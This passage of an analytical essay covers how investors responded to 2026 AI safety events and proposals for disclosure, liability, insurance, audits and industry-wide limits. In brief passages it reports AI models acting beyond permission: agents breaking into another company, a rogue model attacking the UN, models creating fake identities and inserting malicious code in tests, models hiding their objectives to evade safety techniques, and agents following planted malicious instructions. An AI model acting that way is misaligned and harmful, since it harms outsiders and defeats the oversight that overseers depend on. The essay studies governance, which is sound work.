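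The order did not stop Anthropic's plans to list its shares, for which it had submitted confidential papers on 1 June. Its sales kept rising that summer, although customers were without its two best models for several weeks. Sales might have grown faster without the suspension. When revenue is growing this quickly, an order can cost a company billions of dollars without a visible drop in sales.

Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside shareholder, also helped set off the order that took Anthropic's products off the market. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says that Amazon's chief executive took the jailbreak report to the White House, and that at least six companies raised the matter with senior officials within a day. No other investor came as close in 2026 to acting against a model it thought dangerous.

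Amazon did not need votes or have to sell shares to do this. But there is no public record that it asked for a suspension, and it may have wanted only a repair. Its motives are also hard to read, because it sells both Claude and competing models. Still, the episode shows that a shareholder worried about a model can go to the government instead of the board, and that the government may then do much more than the board would have done.

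The government had already punished Anthropic for being too cautious. In February the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon issued two designations labeling the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of revenue were at risk. In March a judge blocked the president's directive and one of the designations.

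Investors continued to back Anthropic despite this, valuing it at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. The essay suggests the refusal may have helped by strengthening the company's reputation with businesses that want AI they can trust.

Less visible changes in Anthropic's safety practices do not seem to have hurt the company either. The independent group SaferAI cut its rating of Anthropic's risk management from "moderate" to "weak" in October 2024 and lowered the score again a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The essay concludes that investors reward caution only when customers can see it. That may be right, but rapid sales growth could also have raised Anthropic's valuation regardless of its safety practices.

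### OpenAI's staged release, security incident and pause

After the action against Anthropic, officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities. Nolan reported that OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide the model into restricted tiers. This was less severe than a suspension, because some customers could use the model immediately, and OpenAI had released a version called GPT-5.6 Sol by late July.

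No OpenAI investor is known to have objected to the staged release or asked for a longer one. SoftBank's shares fell 13% during trading on 26 June, but IANS's *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (2026) attributed the drop to reports that OpenAI might postpone its listing.

In July, the seven giant technology companies that investors call the Magnificent Seven lost $787 billion of value in one day, their worst fall in more than a year. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face the same month, but Revell (2026), in *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears*, blamed the fall on the huge spending plans that Alphabet and Tesla had just announced with their results and on uncertainty about the war with Iran.

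OpenAI's pause in August was more deliberate. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework, so it slowed the release and stopped some of the work. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

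Two close rivals faced similar dangers and made opposite decisions within a week. Both were still preparing to list, so there were no share prices from which to calculate abnormal returns. Those returns would have given some idea of whether shareholders preferred the company that paused or the one that carried on.

Investors' expectations would also have mattered, because share prices respond only to surprises. Few people expected Anthropic to pause. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that it ever would had fallen from about a third to around 2% by June. People who bought Anthropic shares at a $965 billion valuation in May probably assumed that it would keep going. A pause would have surprised them, so it might have lowered the valuation considerably.

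No investor who balked at OpenAI's autumn funding round is known to have said publicly that the pause put them off or that it should have lasted longer. OpenAI had released Astra by early November.

A pause can also protect shareholders from a loss, because releasing early can drive away researchers who want their company to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many, but several senior people who worked on safety or ethics had already left.

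### The fall in AI shares on 14 September

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a long essay calling for a deliberate, worldwide slowdown in AI development. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Altman and Musk said they agreed. Stock markets were closed until Monday, when AI shares fell around the world, according to Choe's Associated Press report, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) gives the changes for U.S. market sectors.

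| Share or index | Change at Monday's close | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (in Tokyo) | −10.7% | A major owner of OpenAI |
| Marvell | −7.32% | Makes chips for data centres |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.86% | Covers chipmakers and companies that supply them |
| Broadcom | −4.77% | Makes AI chips and supplies Anthropic |
| Nvidia | −3.36% | Makes the leading AI chips |
| SpaceX | −2% | Owns xAI |
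| S&P 500 | −0.48% | Covers 500 large companies of all kinds |
| Communication services sector | +2.79% | Includes Alphabet and Meta, which buy huge numbers of AI chips |
| Intuit | +5.5% | Sells software that AI might replace |
| Autodesk | +7.8% | Sells software that AI might replace |

The overall market barely moved, and more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. The losses were concentrated among chipmakers and related companies. In Europe, shares of ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, fell 6%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

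Among cloud companies, Alphabet was up almost 2% and Microsoft 1.6% late that morning, while Amazon was down about 1.6% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). These prices may have changed by the close, but the communication services sector ended the day higher, which suggests that Alphabet, one of its two largest companies, kept its gain.

SoftBank's fall shows why closing prices are safer to use. The shares closed down 10.7%, but The News International reported a 13% fall, which was the day's low according to *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

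SoftBank's shareholders also had two pieces of bad news from Altman, who had supported a slowdown and said that OpenAI would probably not list until 2027. Many investors must have expected the postponement since June, so it probably does not explain the whole fall but could explain much of it.

Lenders were less nervous than shareholders. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, wrote that SoftBank had secured a loan of $11.87 billion to fund its OpenAI investment, more than the $10 billion it had sought. A company must repay its lenders before its shareholders get anything, so lenders have less reason to worry about a slowdown. They may also have agreed to the loan before the weekend.

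Venema (2026), in *Stocks Slip on AI Safety Worries, Rising Oil Prices*, listed energy costs and government bond yields alongside AI safety worries among the causes of the market's fall. Brent crude oil rose 1% to $105.68 a barrel. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% for the first time since October 2023, and traders put the chance of the Federal Reserve raising interest rates that Wednesday at about 90%. Higher interest rates tend to hurt companies that expect most of their profits in the future, including many AI companies.

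But oil and interest rates cannot explain most of what happened to chipmakers. Oil prices eased during the day, which helped the market recover some of its losses, according to the Austrian news agency APA's report *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026). The ten-year yield ended at 4.98%, only 0.02 percentage points higher than on Friday. Higher rates should have hurt software companies too, yet Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe all rose by more than 5%. Something specific to AI must have pushed chipmakers and software companies in opposite directions.

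### Did investors fear the danger or the slowdown?

Monday's closing prices fit an expected slowdown in chip purchases much better than an expected catastrophe. Investors who thought AI was about to cause a catastrophe would have had reason to sell almost everything, including cloud companies, which run the dangerous models and might have to pay for the damage, and software companies, which would suffer too if agents took over the internet. Investors who expected AI companies to buy fewer chips would have sold chipmakers first. They might have bought cloud companies, which could save money, and software companies, which would have more time before AI replaced their products.

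Analysts mostly interpreted the day's trading the same way. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) described investors worrying about whether AI spending could last. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the cloud companies would stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". In *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低*, a Chinese report on the day's trading, David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told 刘 (2026) that slower spending might hurt companies' earnings but leave them with more cash.

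News about spending moved prices more than the most alarming safety warning of the year. The Magnificent Seven fell sharply one day in July because Alphabet and Tesla planned to spend so much. At the end of October, the Nasdaq 100 lost $1 trillion, partly because five technology giants were on course to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. By comparison, if the companies in the S&P 500 were worth about $60 trillion, their combined loss on 14 September was roughly $290 billion.

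Shareholders in a company such as Alphabet might therefore welcome a slowdown across the whole industry. They would keep the revenue from existing data centres and save the cost of new ones, while Nvidia's shareholders would lose the revenue from supplying them.

Alphabet's shareholders would not get the same savings from an official finding against a single model. If Google alone held back a Gemini model for three months, it would lose sales without cutting much of its spending, because it would still have to build data centres to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The gains on 14 September are evidence that some investors like the idea of everyone slowing down, but they are little evidence of how investors would treat one company that waited.

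If a real slowdown would halve the value of chipmakers, the 5.9% fall in the chip index would mean that investors thought the chance of one had risen by about 12 percentage points. If a slowdown would cut their value by only a fifth, the same fall would imply a rise of about 30 points. Nobody knows which assumption is closer, and the other news that day makes both estimates rough.

Investors had several reasons to doubt that a slowdown would happen. Luria pointed out that no developer had announced a halt to training, and he did not believe any would slow down unless they all did. President Trump dismissed the idea the same day, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Chinese developer Z.AI had raised another $5 billion over the weekend. The analyst Dan Ives thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and others would use the time to catch up.

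The danger itself may still have played a part. Amodei's warning about the internet was new and unusually specific, and investors who believed it would have expected governments to restrict AI. Fear of the danger and fear of a slowdown would then both have led them to sell chipmakers' shares. But people inside the developers had been issuing warnings for months, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company in July. AI shares fell sharply over safety only when the people in charge of the leading developers said they wanted to go slower. A testing body's warning to investors about a model might not move share prices much if it didn't change how fast they expected anyone to build or sell AI.

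Shares fell again on 28 September. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) linked the fall to the war with Iran and to news that a rogue OpenAI model had attacked the United Nations. As in July, a frightening incident coincided with bad news about the war, so the fall is poor evidence of how investors reacted to either.

After the September sell-off, Anthropic kept to its plan to go public that autumn. Primack noted that some people on social media had expected it to wait, because the warnings raised new questions about regulation and the company's liability for its products. But Anthropic still stood to earn a great deal of revenue from models it had already released. Amodei had given shareholders an easy opportunity to say they would accept slower growth in return for safer models, but no large investor in a leading developer is known to have said so publicly.

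### California's lawsuit and Anthropic's listing

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, which the state said was the foreseeable result of poor safeguards. A lawsuit makes a public accusation, backed by evidence, and asks a court for an order that may never come, so it differs from both a finding and an order. California is seeking an injunction and civil penalties, which gave investors reason to expect some financial cost even if they did not care about the danger.

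OpenAI was still trying to complete its autumn funding round. New investors may have stayed away because of California's lawsuit, but demand had already been weak for two months when the state sued, so the suit may have had no effect.

SoftBank fell by as much as 16.58% during trading on 20 November. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026) described this as part of a wider fall in Asian technology shares that followed losses on Wall Street. The lawsuit is also an unlikely cause because it was four days old, and share prices usually respond to public news within a day.

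On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called it "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about it. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

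Despite the statement, Anthropic raised more than it had planned. Earlier in the month it had sought up to $64.4 billion. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, not counting the extra shares the banks bought later. The Associated Press called it the largest listing on record in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The price rose 17% on the first day, to about $97.

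The 17% rise is weak evidence that investors ignored the critics. Banks collect most of the orders for new shares over the days before a listing, so most buyers had probably decided before they read the statement. The rise was also close to the average first-day gain for new American listings since 1980, which is a little under 20% according to Jay Ritter's records. The price might have risen more without the statement, or the statement might have made no difference. The critics also told investors little that was new, since Anthropic's own founders had been warning about self-improving AI for months.

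Within a week Anthropic's shares had fallen below $83, Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune. On 25 November they rose while shares of AI infrastructure suppliers kept falling (Deutscher 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). By 4 December they were about 45% above the listing price, at roughly $120. The company had gained more than 40% in value in less than two weeks, with no safety announcement that could explain it.

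Movements this large would hide most reactions to a warning. If Anthropic's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 5% a day, a 5% drop caused by a finding would look like an ordinary bad day. The drop would have to be about 10% before an economist could be fairly confident that the finding caused it.

Anthropic's trading history is also too short to calculate its abnormal returns properly. Economists usually estimate a share's sensitivity to the market from several months of daily prices, and by 4 December Anthropic had traded for only eleven days. If a testing body published a finding about a Claude model in the next few months, economists would have to guess the sensitivity or borrow it from another company. They could then learn something only from a very large fall.

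### Has a government body issued a finding?

There is no clear case on record in which an American or British government body publicly declared that a model from one of the five leading developers posed a serious danger but left the company free to sell it. So nobody has yet seen how investors respond to such a finding.

Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. For example, the models tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into software that anyone can use. Most of the actions involved Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

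The institute named the models and reported alarming behavior in tests, but it did not say they were too dangerous to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI were private at the time, so neither had a share price that could fall. No investor is known to have asked either company to withdraw a model or delay the next one because of the results.

The American testing body CAISI came closer to an actual finding in September 2025, when it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were twelve times as likely as the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The case is almost no help in judging how shareholders react, because a Chinese hedge fund owned DeepSeek and people around the world had already downloaded the model, which left no release to delay.

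American officials reached alarming conclusions about Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026, but they restricted the models instead of publishing a warning and leaving the decision to the companies. If this becomes normal, public warnings from officials may stay rare, because officials can settle milder concerns privately with the developer and issue an order when they are seriously worried. Shareholders would then seldom have to decide how to respond to a warning that had no legal force.

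No investor in any of the five developers is known to have publicly asked for a delay to a model release in response to any of the year's events. The only request that became public came from some Anthropic investors, who wanted Amodei to tone down his talk of doom, according to a report by The Information that Axios relayed. Another investor told Axios that Amodei's warnings were credible and that it was unclear who else in the industry would speak so openly.

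An investor who wanted a delay would probably ask privately, because complaining in public could lower the value of her stake and she might have agreed to keep the company's information confidential. Managers would also have little reason to reveal the request. Still, reporters learned that some investors wanted Amodei to say less, and Amazon's visit to the White House became public within weeks. If large shareholders had often pressed developers to hold back their models, at least one such request would probably have leaked.

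## Proposals to make shareholders heed official findings

Lawyers, insurance specialists and AI researchers have proposed changes that might give shareholders more reason to support a delay after an official risk finding. Most mainly serve other aims, such as compensating victims, so they fit this problem imperfectly.

### A duty to tell investors

An official finding is public, so shareholders can learn of it without the company's help. Disclosure law matters more for test results that a government body sends only to the developer, and for what the developer has learned about the danger since a finding came out.

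American law requires listed companies to report a fixed list of events on Form 8-K within four working days. The list includes serious cybersecurity incidents but not bad results in government safety tests. Companies must also describe their material risks in annual reports and update them each quarter. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whose Risks Count?* that a risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. The SEC has declined to write separate disclosure rules for AI.

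Anthropic would probably not have to report a bad test result at once. It listed as a "non-accelerated filer", which gives it 90 days after the end of the year to publish its annual report. If the American testing body CAISI had privately sent it an alarming result in early December 2026, the model could have been on sale for almost four months before the report was due.

Even then, the company might not have to disclose the result to investors. When the consequences of an event are uncertain, courts consider both how likely they are and how large they would be. A fault in one Gemini model may be too small to matter to Alphabet as a whole, while a fault in Claude could matter more to Anthropic, which earns nearly all its revenue from Claude. But government testing bodies cannot fine anyone, so a bad result has no direct cost. A developer can ignore the result for that reason, and could argue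 that investors don't need to hear about it either.

Investors could rarely sue over silence alone. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company that leaves out information breaks the main rule against securities fraud only if the omission makes something it did say misleading. If Anthropic told investors that its safeguards had passed every test when CAISI had broken through them, shareholders would have grounds to sue.

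A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it knows that it already has. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let shareholders sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million, which was less than two days' profit.

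Anthropic's prospectus would make such a suit difficult because it omits few dangers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also lists the risk that criminals could use the models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks", and discloses that the models have become better at evading some safety techniques by hiding their objectives.

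Suppose a testing body had privately told Anthropic that a Claude model could break into hospital computers, and the share price fell when the result leaked. A shareholder who sued would have to show that the company had misled her about the danger of cyberattacks, and its lawyers would show the judge the page that warned of them. The Google+ case would be of limited help to her, because Alphabet had described something that had already happened as a mere possibility. A test result usually concerns what a model could do, so a warning that criminals could misuse Claude would still be true.

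General warnings may also reduce how far a company's share price falls after an AI incident. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Investors would then have smaller losses to sue over, and managers would feel less pressure from shareholders selling.

Few investors will read all the warnings. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. At 250 words a minute, Anthropic's would take more than four and a half hours to read.

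Still, Anthropic can be specific when it needs to be. Rijo reports that the company's amended filing of 2 November warned that it might "imminently meet" its own policy's definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. Eight days later, the company said it had met that definition. It was about to sell shares, which is when an omission carries the most legal risk, because people who buy in a listing can sue over a material omission from the registration statement without proving intent to deceive.

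That protection covers only what the statement should have contained when it took effect on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), so a test result that arrived in December would not count. Damages are also measured from the offer price of $83. The shares were trading at about $120 in early December, so they would have to fall by more than 30% before people who bought at the listing had any loss to claim.

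Anthropic's candour about AI risks could cost it more in lawsuits by victims. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company warns in its prospectus that its public statements about these risks "may be used against us in litigation". A disclosure that protects Anthropic against a claim by a disappointed shareholder could also help a victim, such as a hospital, prove that the company knew of the danger.

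Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 harmful AI incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after them. For half the incidents, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed or someone attacked it, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Only about 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its warning to refer specifically to what had happened. The study covers incidents rather than government test results, but it suggests that the present general duty to disclose risks produces general warnings.

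The SEC could instead add bad results in government safety tests to the events that companies must report on Form 8-K within four days. Companies would leave out details that would help criminals. Investors would learn of results that are now kept confidential. Other researchers have proposed using Form 8-K for AI incidents. But developers submit to these tests voluntarily, so the duty to report would give them a reason to refuse. Lawmakers would have to make the tests compulsory, or at least make companies disclose a refusal. The duty would not apply to OpenAI as long as it remained a private company.

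Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, called a "Public Risk Statement", describing the harm its products could do to everyone else. A pension fund that owns shares in hospitals and banks as well as Anthropic could use it to estimate the harm to the rest of its portfolio. The idea has some basis in law, because Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect. Chakravorti says Anthropic's reports describe its efforts rather than their results.

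These proposals would help investors learn about a danger, but they would not make an investor want a delay if she still expected to earn more from a release.

### Making shareholders pay for more of the harm

Shareholders would gain more from a delay if they had to pay for more of the harm that models do to outsiders. Stricter liability would help with accidents whose damages a developer can afford but might currently avoid paying because victims cannot prove it was careless. It would not help with the largest disasters, because in the earlier illustration a disaster already costs shareholders their whole stake and they still prefer to release.

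A company fined for releasing a model despite an official finding would owe the money even if no disaster followed. Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to use fines to turn harm to the public into a financial risk for companies. The European Union's AI Act caps fines for large companies at 7% of worldwide annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so 7% would be about $4.8 billion. In the illustration, shareholders were $30 billion better off if the company released at once. Cancelling that advantage would take a fine of 44% of Anthropic's yearly revenue, and a finding backed by such a fine would be hard to distinguish from a government order.

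Trout asks whether insurance companies could do some of regulators' work. The usual worry about insurance is moral hazard, which means people take less care when someone else will pay for their accidents. Insurers can reduce harm overall only if their inspections and conditions outweigh this effect. Trout's best example is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and bases its prices partly on the findings.

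Insurers are unlikely to scrutinize AI developers in a similar way unless the law changes, because existing policies exclude many of the worst disasters. Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of cover against specific catastrophes. A "pure captive", an insurer that covers only the company that owns it, would not satisfy the rule. He thinks requiring many companies to carry small policies would do much less good, because insurers would wait to see what claims came in.

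Insurers told him they might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of that amount a year. He expects that nobody would offer much more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurance companies cover them jointly if the developers did not form one.

At a premium of 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's yearly revenue. Even if a finding doubled the premium, the extra $200 million would be small compared with the $10 billion of lost sales in the illustration. The insurer's main leverage would be its ability to refuse cover, since a developer could not legally operate without it. Insurers already require some customers to adopt specific security measures before covering them against cyberattacks. Similarly, an AI insurer could require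 that, before releasing a model, a developer fix any fault a testing body had found.

Other scholars doubt that insurers can judge how dangerous one AI company is compared with another. Trout agrees this would be hard but argues that insurers could still charge more for larger operations and insist on good practices. In the earlier cases he reviews, insurers priced the risk of nuclear accidents fairly well but did not anticipate terrorism or the business closures of the pandemic. He also warns that if developers were liable only for carelessness, a single insurer might try to keep the industry's standards low, because courts would judge its customers by those standards.

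A mutual insurer would have another weakness after an official finding, because its owners would be the developers, and each would know that it might one day want to release a disputed model itself. Trout expects them to police one another because they would share the losses, which is plausible for accidents that the mutual could pay for. But a $2 billion policy would cover only 0.02% of the illustration's $10 trillion disaster, and Anthropic warns in a filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

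### Audits that investors can rely on

A developer may respond to a finding by announcing that it has fixed the problem, but investors cannot check whether it has. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts verify such claims using confidential information, much as accountants check a company's books. The auditors would interview staff and examine training methods, security, records of safety decisions, and models that the company uses only internally.

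The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. The proposal recommends this level for the leading developers in the near term. Auditors at the top level could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet has the methods for audits at the top two levels.

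The board and executives would get the full audit report, while investors would probably get a public summary of the conclusions and the auditors' confidence in them. Each conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed, for instance when the company altered the model.

Auditors who examined a planned repair could also roughly estimate how much safer it would make the model. Findings usually don't include such an estimate. Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny leads to repairs. Brundage and colleagues note that tests by American and British government bodies revealed problems that developers fixed before release.

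A favourable audit could give investors a reason to dismiss an official finding. Brundage and colleagues suggest that businesses could use audits to show that they took reasonable care in deploying AI. If courts accepted the same argument from developers, a developer with a good audit would expect to pay less after an accident, so its shareholders would have less to gain from waiting.

Auditors may also be reluctant to criticise the company that pays them. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and developers. It also recommends research into other ways of paying auditors and a body to supervise them, like the one that oversees accountants in the United States.

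Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic has since let in six people from the nonprofit METR. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Some redactions protect the public, but they may also remove details investors need to judge the danger.

### What pension funds and asset managers could ask

Large shareholders can question a company's managers without a vote or a lawsuit, and before any finding exists. Sharma proposes that boards apply a three-part test, which investors could easily turn into questions.

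- **Authority to pause:** Who can stop a release, on what evidence, and what has to change before it resumes? Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release.
- **Money for a 90-day delay:** Which computing bills would continue, what has the company promised its customers, and what would happen to its cash and its staff's pay? Sharma chose 90 days as a stress test, not a standard length for every pause.
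- **Consequences for bypassing the rules:** Does the matter go promptly to a board committee, and what happens to the executives responsible?

On authority, an investor in Anthropic might ask who could impose a delay on the chief executive if he disagreed.

Anthropic passes the money test easily. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, so it could cover 90 days of costs without revenue by using only about 7% of its combined cash and share-sale proceeds. OpenAI would find the test much harder, because the money it raised in November would not cover 90 days of losses.

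Outsiders know least about the consequences for executives who break a company's rules. A company can publish a rule without disclosing the penalty, and an executive whose bonus depends on a launch date has a reason to risk breaking the rule.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would demand more precise answers, including a named person, a date, and a number that someone else can check. They would also want someone to have used or tested the power to stop. They would prefer a company's admission that it has never stopped anything to a description of its process. OpenAI can partly meet this standard because its safety committee has formally asked for two delays, though it has not published the dates.

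Asking these questions would prepare investors to act and might make company managers decide in advance how to respond to a finding. But company managers can answer vaguely, and a fund manager gains little from pressing for a better answer. The questions would have more effect at OpenAI, which still needs new money. An investor there could offer to buy shares on condition that the company keep enough cash to survive a 90-day delay.

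### Limits on the whole industry

Under all of these proposals, shareholders would still fear losing the developer's lead to rivals, which was the largest cost of delay in the illustration. A limit on the pace of the whole industry would remove that fear. The limit has the greatest effect when combined with a liability rule that excuses a company if it took enough care, as this table (in billions of dollars) shows.

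| What happens | Shareholders' gain from delay | Their cost of delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals release, and the developer is liable however careful it was | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| Rivals release, but waiting would free the developer from liability | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Rivals also wait, and the developer is liable however careful it was | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Rivals also wait, and waiting would free the developer from liability | 30 | 10 | +20 |

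Only the last combination gives shareholders a financial reason to prefer the delay. It requires rivals to wait as well, and a finding about one company's model would not normally stop them from releasing theirs. A law could solve this by covering every model with the same ability, whichever company developed it. For example, if a testing body found that a Claude model could break into hospital computer systems, no developer could release a model with that ability until the model had adequate safeguards.

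AI developers would take a legal risk if they agreed among themselves on when to release models. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. Developers could probably share safety research or jointly ask Congress for a limit, but they would want a law protecting them before making a binding agreement on release dates.

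Investors with shares in several developers face a similar risk. In 2024 a group of states led by Texas sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. The fund managers denied it, but in August 2025 a judge let most of the case proceed. If a fund manager asked OpenAI's owners, Google and Anthropic to slow down together, its lawyers would probably object.

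A limit would also be hard to enforce. Officials can easily see when a company releases a model, but a company could obey a limit on releases and still use a more advanced model internally to build the next one. A limit on development would need inspectors or reliable records of how companies use their chips. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that American and Soviet inspectors began visiting the other side's missile bases under a 1987 agreement. Even hostile rivals can therefore sometimes accept checks, though missiles are much easier to count than improvements in software.

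Developers would be strongly tempted to cheat. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this would expect to lose ground by obeying a limit, and would have good reason to suspect that its competitors were not obeying it.

### Would stronger investors make releases more dangerous?

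Investors with better information and more influence might use them to push for faster development. The only safety-related request that Anthropic's investors are known to have made in 2026 was for Dario Amodei to talk less about doom, and shareholders at Microsoft and Amazon have rejected even requests for reports. Most people who buy shares in a developer expect it to grow fast, because those who fear the technology can invest elsewhere.

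Shareholders could also use any new power at any time, while official findings will probably be rare. A shareholder who could force a delay after a finding could press for faster releases for the rest of the year. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe, and investors would complain on Anthropic's quarterly calls. Even Sharma's test could backfire, because a finance chief who published the cost of a 90-day delay would show shareholders how much money caution was costing them.

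On this view, it would be better not to rely on shareholders. Congress could let a testing body block a dangerous model regardless of what investors knew or wanted. Or the law could protect boards that do not answer to investors, such as the one that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour moving in stages towards outside supervisors with legal power to stop a system.

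This is a good argument against giving shareholders more votes but a weaker one against the other proposals. Audits and disclosure would also inform directors, customers and courts. A board that ignores investors still needs to know what is happening inside the company, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's safety committee knew this before July's break-in. An insurer could refuse cover, or a law could make rivals wait, even if shareholders were not cautious.

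A government with binding authority to block unsafe models could also use it to punish a developer. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns of "disproportionate regulatory action" and of enforcement that similar rivals might not face, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The concern has some precedent. In August a federal court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in their dispute over military uses of Claude, Nolan reports, although a divided appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's measures the next month. A law that let a testing body block releases would need clear standards and a quick appeal to a judge.

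Changing the financial incentives could also change what investors want. Shares in several large buyers of AI chips rose on 14 September, when an industry-wide slowdown briefly seemed possible. If rivals also had to wait, and if waiting protected a company in court, many shareholders who now want speed would have a financial reason to accept a delay. Without those changes, giving shareholders more power over releases would probably help those who want faster releases.
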